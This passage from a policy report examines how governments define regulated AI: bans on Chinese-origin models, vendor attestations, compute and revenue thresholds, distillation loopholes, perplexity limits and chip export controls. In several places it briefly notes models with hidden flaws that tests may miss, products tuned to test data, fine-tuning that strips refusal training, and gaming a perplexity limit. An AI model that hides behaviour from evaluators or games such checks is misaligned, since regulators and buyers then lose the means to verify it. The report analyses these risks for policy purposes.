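The first definition is easy to check, but it would make the ban almost useless against open-weight models, since any American company can sell one under its own name. The second covers Statute and probably fits best if the concern is hidden flaws in the weights, because fine-tuning can leave much of the original model's behaviour in place. The third would also cover models trained by distillation. It could apply to a great many products, including an American model with a few thousand examples generated by Chinese models in its training data.

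M-25-22 raises the same difficulty in reverse, because it tells agencies to favour AI "developed and produced in the United States". Statute's maker could say it developed the product in Ohio, and a competitor could answer that most of the development took place in China.

Other concerns call for different rules. If the government fears that a model will send data to China, where the model runs and what it can connect to matter more than where it was developed. A Chinese model on an isolated American server may be safer in this respect than an American product that relies on a foreign data centre. Dependence on Chinese suppliers is another concern. An agency's existing copy of a model will keep working, but the agency may need the supplier for the next version. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that new licences already require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

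The best argument for barring models by origin is that tests may miss a dangerous flaw. According to the report, Chinese models can differ in behaviour and security "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". If that is right, an agency cannot rely on a good test result for Statute. But origin is only a proxy for the flaw, so the bar would exclude harmless Chinese models and admit an American model with the same flaw.

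### Vendor attestations and tests at delivery

A buyer could ask Statute's maker to sign an attestation, a formal statement that names the base model and any models whose outputs the company used in training. The report also recommends an AI bill of materials, which would work like a list of ingredients. Both are cheap, can cover parts of a model's history that leave no trace in the finished product, and make it easier to punish a vendor that lies. But a vendor can disclose only what it knows, and a small software company may have bought its model from another American firm without learning where that firm got it.

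The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) reports that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies or by assessors they choose. An attestation about origin would be another such claim unless the buyer could check it.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's attestation | The model's full history, if the vendor knows it and is honest | Lies and ignorance |
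| Bill of materials | Which models and data the product contains | Anything an earlier supplier concealed |
| Comparison with published weights | Descent from a known open-weight model | Distillation, or a base model that nobody has published |
| Tests at delivery | How the product performs on the tested tasks | Origin, rare or hidden behaviour, later updates |

Comparing two models' weights is the most direct way to check whether one was fine-tuned from the other. A fine-tuned model usually keeps its base model's architecture, and most of its weights stay close to the originals, so an inspector with both sets can look for this resemblance. The vendor would have to give the inspector access, and it may resist if the weights are its main asset. An independent laboratory could make the comparison and tell the agency only the result. A distilled model has its own weights, so the inspector would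 need training records instead.

Tests at delivery better establish what the product does. M-25-22 directs agencies to seek demonstrations and tests before they buy, where practicable, in conditions close to real use. For high-impact AI, M-25-21 requires testing even if the vendor withholds the model and its code. The agency can query the system and examine the answers, or give the vendor test data and obtain the results. The first method is safer because a vendor that has the test data can tune its product to it.

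An attestation or test of the current version is weak evidence about later versions. If Statute runs on its maker's servers, the maker could replace the Chinese base model with a newer one overnight, and the agency might notice only a change in style. For any change of model, a contract could require advance notice, a new attestation and a repeat of the original tests. The agency could also ask the system a fixed set of questions at random times, which would give it some chance of catching an unreported change.

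## Thresholds on training compute and company revenue

A government department can test a model before buying it, but lawmakers who want precautions taken during training have to decide which models to cover before there is anything to test. Most laws on the most advanced models therefore use a threshold of training compute, which developers can estimate in advance. Three American states also set a revenue threshold for the heavier duties.

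### Estimating training compute

For a common type of language model, the estimate takes one line of arithmetic. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model trains on, counting repeats. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

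Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. This is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 but below the American states' threshold of 10^26. Suppose the developer then distils this model into one with 70 billion parameters, using one trillion tokens of the larger model's output. Training the smaller model takes about 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP, far below both thresholds, even if it can do most of what the larger one can.

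The formula works for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many recent models are sparse and use only some of their parameters for each token. If a sparse model had 400 billion parameters but used 40 billion for each token, training it on the same data would take about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold. It would probably be less capable than the dense model of the same size, but not ten times less capable.

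A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the running time in seconds, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed it achieves in practice. In one of the Commission's examples, training a model took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. At a peak of 989 trillion operations per second per chip and 50% utilisation, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. On the same assumptions, 20,000 of these chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in about twelve days and 10^26 in about four months.

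Outsiders can check part of this calculation. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, but it may have to guess the utilisation. Assuming 30% instead of 50% would cut the compute estimate by 40%.

The Commission accepts an estimate if the provider believes it is accurate to within 30%. A provider could therefore report 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith for a model that used 1.04 × 10^25. The margin is reasonable for an estimate made before training, but it makes the threshold less exact.

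### Where the thresholds are

| Law | Compute threshold | Revenue test | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP, if the model generates language, or images or video from text | None | August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP | None | August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 operations | More than $500 million a year, for the heavier duties | January 2026 |
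| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Same as California | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10^26 operations | Same as California | January 2027, with some duties later |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) calls a model above the compute threshold a "frontier model" and its maker a "frontier developer". Every frontier developer must publish basic information about each new model and report serious safety incidents to the state. A frontier developer that also exceeds the revenue threshold is a "large frontier developer", which must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise its risk assessments.

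New York's current definitions, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), are nearly identical. Illinois uses the same two tests, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that Illinois is the first state to require independent audits under such a law. The laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in these states, including developers based elsewhere, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

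None of these laws relies on compute alone. In the three states, a frontier model must also be a foundation model, meaning that it was trained on broad data, has general outputs and can be adapted to many tasks, so a huge chess program would not count. The EU's lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, is only an indication that a model is general-purpose. The Commission does not consider a model general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, even if it used 10^24 FLOP, while a model below the threshold is general-purpose if it can competently do a wide range of tasks.

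The EU's higher threshold creates a rebuttable presumption, and the Commission can also designate models trained with less compute. The American states have no equivalent, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is outside their definitions however dangerous it is.

### The origins of 10^26

President Biden's 2023 executive order set the threshold for its reporting duties at 10^26 operations. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that the most capable models at the time had used at most 5 × 10^25, so a model above the threshold would differ significantly from the models people knew. The number did not correspond to any known level of danger, and the Center for Data Innovation argues that definitions based on it have no strong technical basis. The Center reports that in February 2025 xAI's Grok 3 became the first model to pass the threshold, so it no longer separated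 known models from unknown ones by the time California adopted it.

The order set a much lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained "using primarily biological sequence data", such as gene and protein sequences. Specialised models can be useful for biological research, and potentially for weapons, with far less training compute than general language models use.

The word "primarily" made this threshold easy to avoid. The order would have covered a model trained entirely on biological sequences with 5 × 10^23 operations. If the developer then trained the model on a slightly larger amount of ordinary text, biological data would make up less than half of the total, and the threshold would rise to 10^26. The model would become exempt, although it had learned from just as much biological data. A rule that counted only the compute spent on biological data would avoid this problem, but developers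 would have to track that compute separately.

The three state laws do not set a lower threshold for biological models. Because they cover only models with general outputs, they would probably exclude a specialised biological model even if they had a lower threshold.

### Revenue and spending tests

California's revenue test counts the gross revenue of a developer and its affiliates for the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share an owner with it. A large company therefore cannot avoid the heavier duties by moving its AI research into a small subsidiary. Revenue is also easier to verify than compute, because companies already report it to tax authorities and often to investors.

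The test is meant to spare smaller companies, but revenue is a weak indicator of a model's risk. A start-up could raise $5 billion from investors, train one of the world's most capable models and sell nothing. It would be a frontier developer but would not have to publish a framework. Classification also lags behind revenue, so a company that passed $500 million in March 2027 would not count as large until January 2028. California's legislature acknowledged part of the problem in the law's findings, where it stated that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that more legislation may then be necessary.

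New York first tried a test based on spending. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a model was generally covered only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. The duties would have applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training such models, including start-ups with no sales.

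A spending test exempts larger training runs as computing gets cheaper. If an hour on an H100 costs $3, and the chip performs as in the Commission's example, 10^26 operations cost about $170 million. At $1.50 an hour, the same training run costs about $84 million and the model is exempt. New York's definition also counted only the final training run and let the developer assess the market price, so a company that trained a model in several stages could have argued that most of its spending did not count.

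Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. She wrote in her memorandum that the act would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, replaced the spending tests with California's revenue test.

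### Distilled models

The amendments also removed a clause on distillation, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes. New York's original act had covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's compute cost more than $5 million. The final law covers a distilled model only if training that model itself takes more than 10^26 operations. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* concludes more broadly that the law does not cover distilled models.

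The removed clause was narrower than it sounds. Training the 70-billion-parameter model on one trillion tokens would have cost roughly $700,000, assuming about 236,000 hours on H100 chips at $3 an hour. That is below the clause's $5 million threshold, so the model would have been exempt even if its teacher had been a frontier model. To pass the threshold, the developer would have had to train it on about seven trillion tokens.

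The clause also would not have covered most small companies that distilled a larger rival's model, because the duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on frontier models. It would mainly have affected large developers' own smaller models. That would still have been useful, since a large developer may have far more customers for its cheap distilled model than for the expensive original. Without the clause, the developer has to publish a report on the original but not on the distilled model.

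The EU's treatment of distillation depends partly on who does it. When a provider estimates whether its model exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, it can leave out the compute used to train the teacher model. But it must include the compute the teacher used to generate training data, including data the provider discarded, unless the data are publicly accessible.

For the 70-billion-parameter model, generating one trillion tokens with the 400-billion-parameter teacher would add about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, for a total of 1.2 × 10^24. If the developer generated ten trillion tokens and kept the best tenth, the total would be about 8.4 × 10^24, still below the threshold. Generating fifteen trillion would put the total above the threshold. The developer could then bring the total back down without changing the model by publishing the data, because it would no longer have to count the compute used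 to generate them. However, few companies would want to give the data to their competitors.

If the same company trained both models, the Commission might not treat the smaller one as separate. It counts a provider's later development of a model as part of that model's lifecycle, and it mentions distillation as one of the techniques that make models hard to tell apart. The larger model's duties would then also apply to the distilled model. The guidelines do not settle the question, and the company could object that the smaller model has its own weights and training run, and that the Commission treats the larger model separately in its instructions for estimating compute.

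This approach could not cover a rival that distilled the same teacher. The rival's model would still be a general-purpose model, because its training used more than 10^23 FLOP, but the law would not presume that it has systemic risk. Two nearly identical models could thus be subject to different duties because different companies trained them.

The official compute figure also depends on how the developer builds the smaller model. If the developer prunes the larger model, cutting parts out of it, the new model starts with some of the old weights, and the Commission expects the developer to include the compute that trained them. If the smaller model instead starts with random weights and learns only from the larger model's outputs, the developer can leave that compute out. The second method usually takes more compute but produces the lower official figure.

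### Models that another company modifies

The EU has a separate test for companies that modify someone else's general-purpose model. In principle, such a company becomes the provider of the new model only if its changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

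For the 400-billion-parameter model, a third of the original training compute is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. A company that fine-tuned it with 10^24 FLOP, a very large amount for fine-tuning, would be far below this threshold. If a modifier cannot find out or estimate how much compute the original model used, it should use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

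The Commission chose a proportion because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. A fixed threshold would make it easier to modify small models without becoming a provider. This is sensible, but some of the most dangerous modifications take very little compute, whatever the model's size. Fine-tuning on a small set of examples can undo much of a model's training to refuse harmful requests.

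The general principle could still cover such a modification, because removing safeguards may significantly change the systemic risk. But a small company that checks its compute first and stops after finding that it used less than 1% would probably never consider the principle. The Commission says that few modifications may currently pass the one-third test and that the test is mainly meant for the future.

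California counts the computing power used in the original training run together with that used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by stopping the first run just below 10^26 operations and continuing under another name. However, a frontier developer is someone who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power. A start-up that downloads a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and adds 10^24 of its own therefore appears to have a frontier model without being a frontier developer. This protects start-ups from duties they could hardly perform, such as documenting how another company trained the model, but it may leave nobody with duties for the modified version.

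### Federal bills and a threshold of 10^25

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in 2026, would set national rules with similar coverage. It has the same compute threshold as California, according to the Center for Data Innovation. Its main duties would apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, ArcaMax reports.

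In July, the two representatives introduced the part on advanced models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Its requirements vary with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, said it would focus on a "handful of companies".

Two later proposals would impose stricter duties on covered developers. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The stricter the duties, the more a developer can gain by staying outside the definition. A threshold that is adequate for a law on publishing documents may therefore be inadequate for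 a law that requires approval.

In October 2026 David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objected to another draft with a threshold of 10^25. He called it an "Anthropic-written safety bill" and warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies.

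The prediction is plausible for a bill that uses compute alone. At $3 an hour for an H100, 10^25 operations cost about $17 million, which many start-ups can afford, and the cost will probably fall. A revenue test would resolve most of the objection by exempting start-ups with few sales from the main duties. It would not address the argument for a low threshold, that a model can be dangerous even if its maker is small and other companies have trained larger ones.

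### Whether the threshold is going out of date

Critics of the 10^26 threshold say that it will cover too many models and that it will miss dangerous ones, and both criticisms can be right.

The research group Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 operations of training compute by 2027 and more than 200 will by 2030, according to the Center for Data Innovation. Crowell & Moring says that only a handful exceed it now. The Center objects that lawmakers wanted to cover a small group but will end up regulating a couple of hundred models, many of which pose no catastrophic risk.

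How serious this is depends on why lawmakers chose the threshold. If they want to watch the most advanced models, the threshold has to rise as developers train larger ones. If they are worried that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the two-hundredth model with that ability may be as dangerous as the first. It might be less dangerous if governments have since improved their defences, or if the same help is freely available elsewhere. Either would be a reason to reassess the risk, which can't be judged from the number of models alone.

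The projection also counts models, but most of the burden falls on companies. One large developer might release ten of the 200 models under a single framework, and the revenue test would exempt smaller developers from needing a framework.

The threshold misses more models as training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that took 10^26 operations in 2025 would take 1.25 × 10^25 in 2028. A developer could then reproduce a model that was once covered without having any duties under the state laws. Distillation has the same effect more quickly, at least for developers with access to a stronger model.

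Many recent models also reason at length before answering. A developer can improve their answers to hard questions by letting them reason for longer, which uses more compute per answer but adds nothing to the training total. California and the EU do count reinforcement learning toward that total, so a developer does not lower it by moving spending from pre-training to reinforcement learning.

The threshold still has practical advantages. A developer generally cannot measure a model's capabilities until it has trained the model. The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy but the most suitable approach at present, partly because many developers need a condition that is simple to check. Anyone who wants to replace it with capability tests must also decide which tests to use, who runs them, and what happens if a developer does not try hard to bring out the model's abilities.

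The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have a federal agency develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. A compute threshold could still identify which developers have to test their models for these capabilities. It would need to be low enough to include efficient and distilled models, so most of the models it included would be harmless. That is acceptable if the first requirement is a short set of tests, but much less so if it is an audit.

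California's law requires a state agency to review the definitions every year. The agency must consider whether developers can apply them before training, how simple they are and whether outsiders can verify the result. All three criteria favour thresholds based on compute over ones based on capabilities. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill notes that the legislature dropped a provision allowing the Attorney General to adjust which developers the bill covered, so the agency can only recommend changes. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists which companies to cover among the choices that will shape how the law works.

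### Training just under a threshold

There is no well-documented case of a developer deliberately keeping a model's training compute just under 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Yew and colleagues' scenario of distilling a model to get below the EU threshold is hypothetical.

In California, a company that can spend well over $100 million on a training run is unlikely to accept a weaker model just to avoid the duties in the state's AI safety law. The legislature found that the major companies had already been publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

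The incentive is stronger near the EU threshold. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Suppose a medium-sized developer plans to train a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, which would take 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Using 16 trillion tokens instead would lower the total to 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and the developer would avoid the presumption of systemic risk. The model would probably be only slightly worse.

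It would be hard to prove that the developer had done this to avoid the law. The developer could say it had run out of good data or money, and either might be true. Researchers could look for an unusual number of models just below 10^25, but many developers do not publish their training compute, and outside estimates are often too uncertain to distinguish 9.6 × 10^24 from 1.2 × 10^25.

The developer's own plans would be better evidence. The Commission expects providers to estimate compute before a large training run and to document their assumptions. If the first plan had 20 trillion tokens and a second plan, written after a meeting with lawyers, had 16 trillion, it would be fairly clear that the developer had made the cut to stay under the threshold. But training on less data would not break the law. It would be more useful for the Commission to ask whether the resulting model was dangerous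 enough to designate anyway.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Some of these problems arise because whether the laws apply is determined one model at a time. Entity-based regulation would instead select the companies that do the most advanced AI research and regulate their conduct as a whole. Banking supervisors similarly examine how a bank manages its risks rather than approving each loan.

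The case for this approach is strongest for duties that concern the whole company, such as protecting weights from theft, investigating employees' warnings and controlling how staff use unreleased models. A company may also have dozens of models in development at once, some of which it will combine, distil or abandon. Deciding which of them are legally separate takes effort and does little for safety. If the duties apply to everything the company develops, it cannot avoid them by distilling a model or by stopping a training run just below a threshold.

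Such a law still needs a way to choose which companies it covers. It could use yearly spending on AI research, including salaries, experiments and final training runs. The table compares a hypothetical spending threshold of $1 billion a year with existing definitions. "Yes" means that the model falls within the definition. In the last two columns, it means that the developer also has the heavier duties for that model.

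| Model | EU, 10^25 | California, frontier model | California, large developer | Company spends over $1 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A large company's main model, 3 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same company's distilled model, 10^24 | Arguable | No | No | Yes |
| Model from a start-up with no sales and $2 billion in yearly research spending, 3 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
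| Model from a small company that spends $50 million a year, 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No | No | No |

The spending test covers the distilled model and the start-up, neither of which is subject to California's heavier duties. It doesn't cover the small company, which may be the most important case if advanced models become much cheaper to train. A small company could also distil a model from a larger one and release the weights. Regulating the company after that would do little to control the model.

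Companies could also try to stay under a spending threshold by classifying AI researchers as product engineers or having a partner buy the computing power. An affiliates rule like California's would cover subsidiaries but not necessarily an independent partner. The threshold could also cover companies it wasn't meant for. A carmaker that spends $1 billion on self-driving research would count unless the law excluded specialised systems.

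California's law already partly regulates companies. Large developers must describe how they manage risks from using their models internally, even before they release them, and whistleblower protections apply to developers' staff. But a company becomes a frontier developer only by training, or starting to train, a frontier model, and its framework has to cover only its frontier models. The legislature could keep the compute and revenue thresholds and extend the framework to all general-purpose models that a large frontier developer makes. This would cover the company's own distilled models without adding duties for start-ups, though a rival's distilled model would still be exempt.

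### Perplexity as a threshold

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea that came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

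Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it typically gives the actual next token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, and if that probability rises to one in four, its perplexity falls to 4. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would require safeguards once a model's perplexity fell below a certain value.

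Unlike training compute, perplexity is a property of the finished model. A developer that found a more efficient way to train would reach a perplexity limit with less compute, so the limit would not go out of date the way a compute limit would. An outsider with suitable access to the model could also measure perplexity in a short test, without seeing training records. However, before training, a developer can only predict perplexity, and models are hard to compare fairly because they divide text into tokens differently.

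Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

The last objection is the most serious. Pre-training teaches a model to predict text, so it directly lowers perplexity. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at writing software or carrying out long tasks without improving its predictions of ordinary text, and may even worsen them. A company that had reached the limit could therefore switch its computing from pre-training to reinforcement learning and make the model far more capable without lowering its perplexity.

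A company could also fine-tune a model to predict the test passages badly while leaving its other abilities mostly intact. Testing the model as it was at the end of pre-training would prevent this if the company handed over the right version, but it would not measure abilities that came from later training. To cover those, companies would need to test what the finished model can do, or also count the compute they spent on reinforcement learning.

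## Performance limits in chip export controls

Nobody has documented a developer training a model just under a compute threshold, but there is good evidence that the chips used to train models have been designed to stay just under performance limits. Since 2022, companies have needed a US government licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China, because the government wants to keep them from China's military and surveillance programmes. The rules define these chips by performance, and Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, has repeatedly designed products for China that fall just outside the definition.

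### The 2022 rule and the A800

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) applied to chips from 21 October 2022. The bureau (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, covered a chip only if it reached two limits at once:

- **Processing power:** 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation.
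- **Bandwidth:** 600 gigabytes per second to and from other chips.

The bandwidth limit had a technical rationale. Developers train large models on thousands of chips at once, and the chips must constantly exchange results. If the connections are slow, the chips spend much of their time waiting.

Nvidia's A100 was at or just above both limits. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and multiplying 312 by 16 gives 4,992. It exchanges data at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia already knew roughly where the limits would be, because in August 2022 the US government had told it to stop selling the A100 and the newer H100 to China without a licence.

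By November, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the A100's processing power but a bandwidth of only 400 gigabytes per second. In 2023 it added the H800, a version of the H100 with bandwidth reduced from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. The rule also covered chips that someone could program to reach the limits, so Nvidia made the reduction permanent.

### Total processing performance

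A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the bandwidth limit. BIS had learned that some chips outside the first rule offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". That passage does not name the A800 or H800, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that Nvidia had designed its chips for China around the bandwidth limit.

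The processing limit stayed at 4,800, but reaching it was now enough for the rule to cover a chip. Companies had complained that "operations" had no agreed meaning, so BIS also introduced a formula for total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate computations the chip can theoretically perform per second. Each computation is a multiplication and an addition, so it counts as two operations in the formula. The A100 can perform 156 trillion of these computations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992. Manufacturers usually advertise the doubled figure, which for the A100 is 312 trillion operations per second.

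"Yes" in the table means that the rule covers the chip.

| Chip | Trillions of operations per second × bits | TPP | Bandwidth to other chips (GB/s) | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 × 16 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 312 × 16 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 989 × 16 | 15,824 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 989 × 16 | 15,824 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 148 × 16 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |
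| RTX 4090 (gaming) | 661 × 8 | 5,288 | 64 | No | Yes |
| RTX 4090D (gaming) | 588 × 8 | 4,704 | 64 | No | No |

If TPP were the only limit, a buyer could replace one powerful chip with several smaller ones. BIS therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 is in the strictest tier if its density is at least 5.92. A middle tier covers less powerful data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Companies could export middle-tier chips to China if they notified BIS first and it did not object.

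Nvidia's next data-centre chip for China, the H20, fell outside both tiers. Its TPP is 2,368, just below the 2,400 threshold. Its area is about 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 2.9, below the 3.2 threshold. If the H20 had been 1.4% faster, Nvidia would have had to notify BIS before exporting it.

### Gaming cards in data centres

The 2023 rule also uses a label. It exempts chips with a TPP below 4,800 if they are not "designed or marketed for use in datacenters". BIS wanted to avoid covering more consumer chips as they became faster.

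The RTX 4090D is exempt because Nvidia markets it as a gaming card. Nvidia released it in China at the end of 2023 to replace the RTX 4090, with about 11% fewer processing cores. Its TPP is 98% of the limit. Its density is about 7.7, which would put the same chip in the strictest tier if Nvidia marketed it for data centres.

The exemption depends on a chip's design and marketing rather than its use, so it still seems to apply if a Chinese company fills a data centre with RTX 4090Ds. In late 2023, hardware news sites reported that Chinese workshops were moving processors from RTX 4090s onto boards with coolers suited to servers. It is also unclear whose marketing counts. If a Chinese server company advertised the cards for data centres, Nvidia could say it had never done so itself.

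Other export rules depend on how chips will be used. A seller needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a Chinese supercomputer, which BIS defines by total computing power within a limited space. About 2,700 RTX 4090Ds in one hall would meet that definition. But a seller may not know what happens to cards it sells through shops.

The label has some basis in the product. The RTX 4090D has only 24 gigabytes of memory and no fast connection to other cards, so it is poorly suited to training large models. Nvidia's licence for its gaming software also prohibits most data-centre use. However, many smaller models fit on one card, and a company that has ignored the label may also ignore the licence.

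### What TPP did not measure

The H20 has about 15% of the H100's total processing performance (TPP), but it reads from memory faster, at about 4,000 gigabytes per second compared with 3,350. This memory speed makes it good at running trained models.

Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters of one byte each, so its weights fill 70 gigabytes. To produce one token for one user, the chip has to read all the weights from memory. This takes the H20 about 17.5 milliseconds and the H100 about 21. The arithmetic takes less than half a millisecond on either chip, so the H100's much greater processing power hardly matters.

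The H20's advantage disappears when a chip serves many users at once, because the chip can read the weights once for all of them. With a hundred users, the arithmetic alone would take the H20 about 47 milliseconds, while the H100 would still finish the whole step in about 21. The H20 was therefore much weaker than the H100 for some work and slightly better for other work, and no single number could describe both.

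The distinction between running and training models has also become less clear. During reinforcement learning, a model generates many long answers, so a chip that generates text well can contribute to training.

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell China the H20, or any chip that matched its memory bandwidth or its bandwidth to other chips. This restored a limit on bandwidth between chips, which BIS had removed in 2023, and added one on memory bandwidth, which BIS had left out. According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the administration reversed the decision three months later. In August, Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

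### A limit drawn around the H200

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200 in exchange for a 25% fee to the government, as JD Supra reports. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, nearly seven times the H20's. The announcement also covered a comparable AMD chip, the MI325X.

*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect in January. Chips like the H200 still need a licence, but BIS now considers each application individually instead of presuming that it will refuse. To qualify for individual review, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

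The MI325X has a TPP of 20,800, 1% below the limit, according to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*. AMD launched the chip in 2024, before the limit existed, so it didn't design the chip to fall just under the limit. The government chose a limit that would include the chip, and BIS names it in the rule as an example of a chip that qualifies.

The new rule would make it difficult for a company to design another chip for China around these limits. A chip qualifies only if it was already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. For each chip, the total processing performance a company exports to China must also be no more than half of what it has shipped to American customers. A chip made only for China would have no American sales, so the company could not export any.

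An independent American laboratory must also test samples from every shipment. Under the 2022 rule, BIS relied on the highest performance the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure. None of these safeguards applies to chips below the 2023 limits, so a company could still design a new chip to stay under those limits.

### Licensing decisions in 2026

Individual review gives officials more control than a fixed limit does, but it makes the outcome depend on who the officials are and what they want. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

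A congressional committee found that by 11 May 2026, BIS had approved exports of 879,868 H200 and MI325X chips to companies with Chinese ties. Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell them more than 3.4 million. ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reports that the approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Defense Department has identified as having ties to the Chinese military. Applicants must confirm that their chips are not for a "military end user", but BIS has its own definition of that term, so it can approve chips for a company that the Defense Department has linked to the military.

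According to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026), Kessler told Congress in July that H200 exports to China had been "minimal" so far. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that China required its own import licences and approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Most of the chips each company was allowed to buy had to stay outside mainland China.

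Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October. In November, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had since stopped shipping them, but she did not explain why or say whether it would resume, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

Chinese companies can also use chips without importing them. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, has rented Chinese companies computing power from Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres. Newsday's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that on 16 November, BIS issued a rule requiring overseas data centres with customers from China and several other countries to identify their end users. The rule also requires more licences for chip sales to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore,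 where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on.

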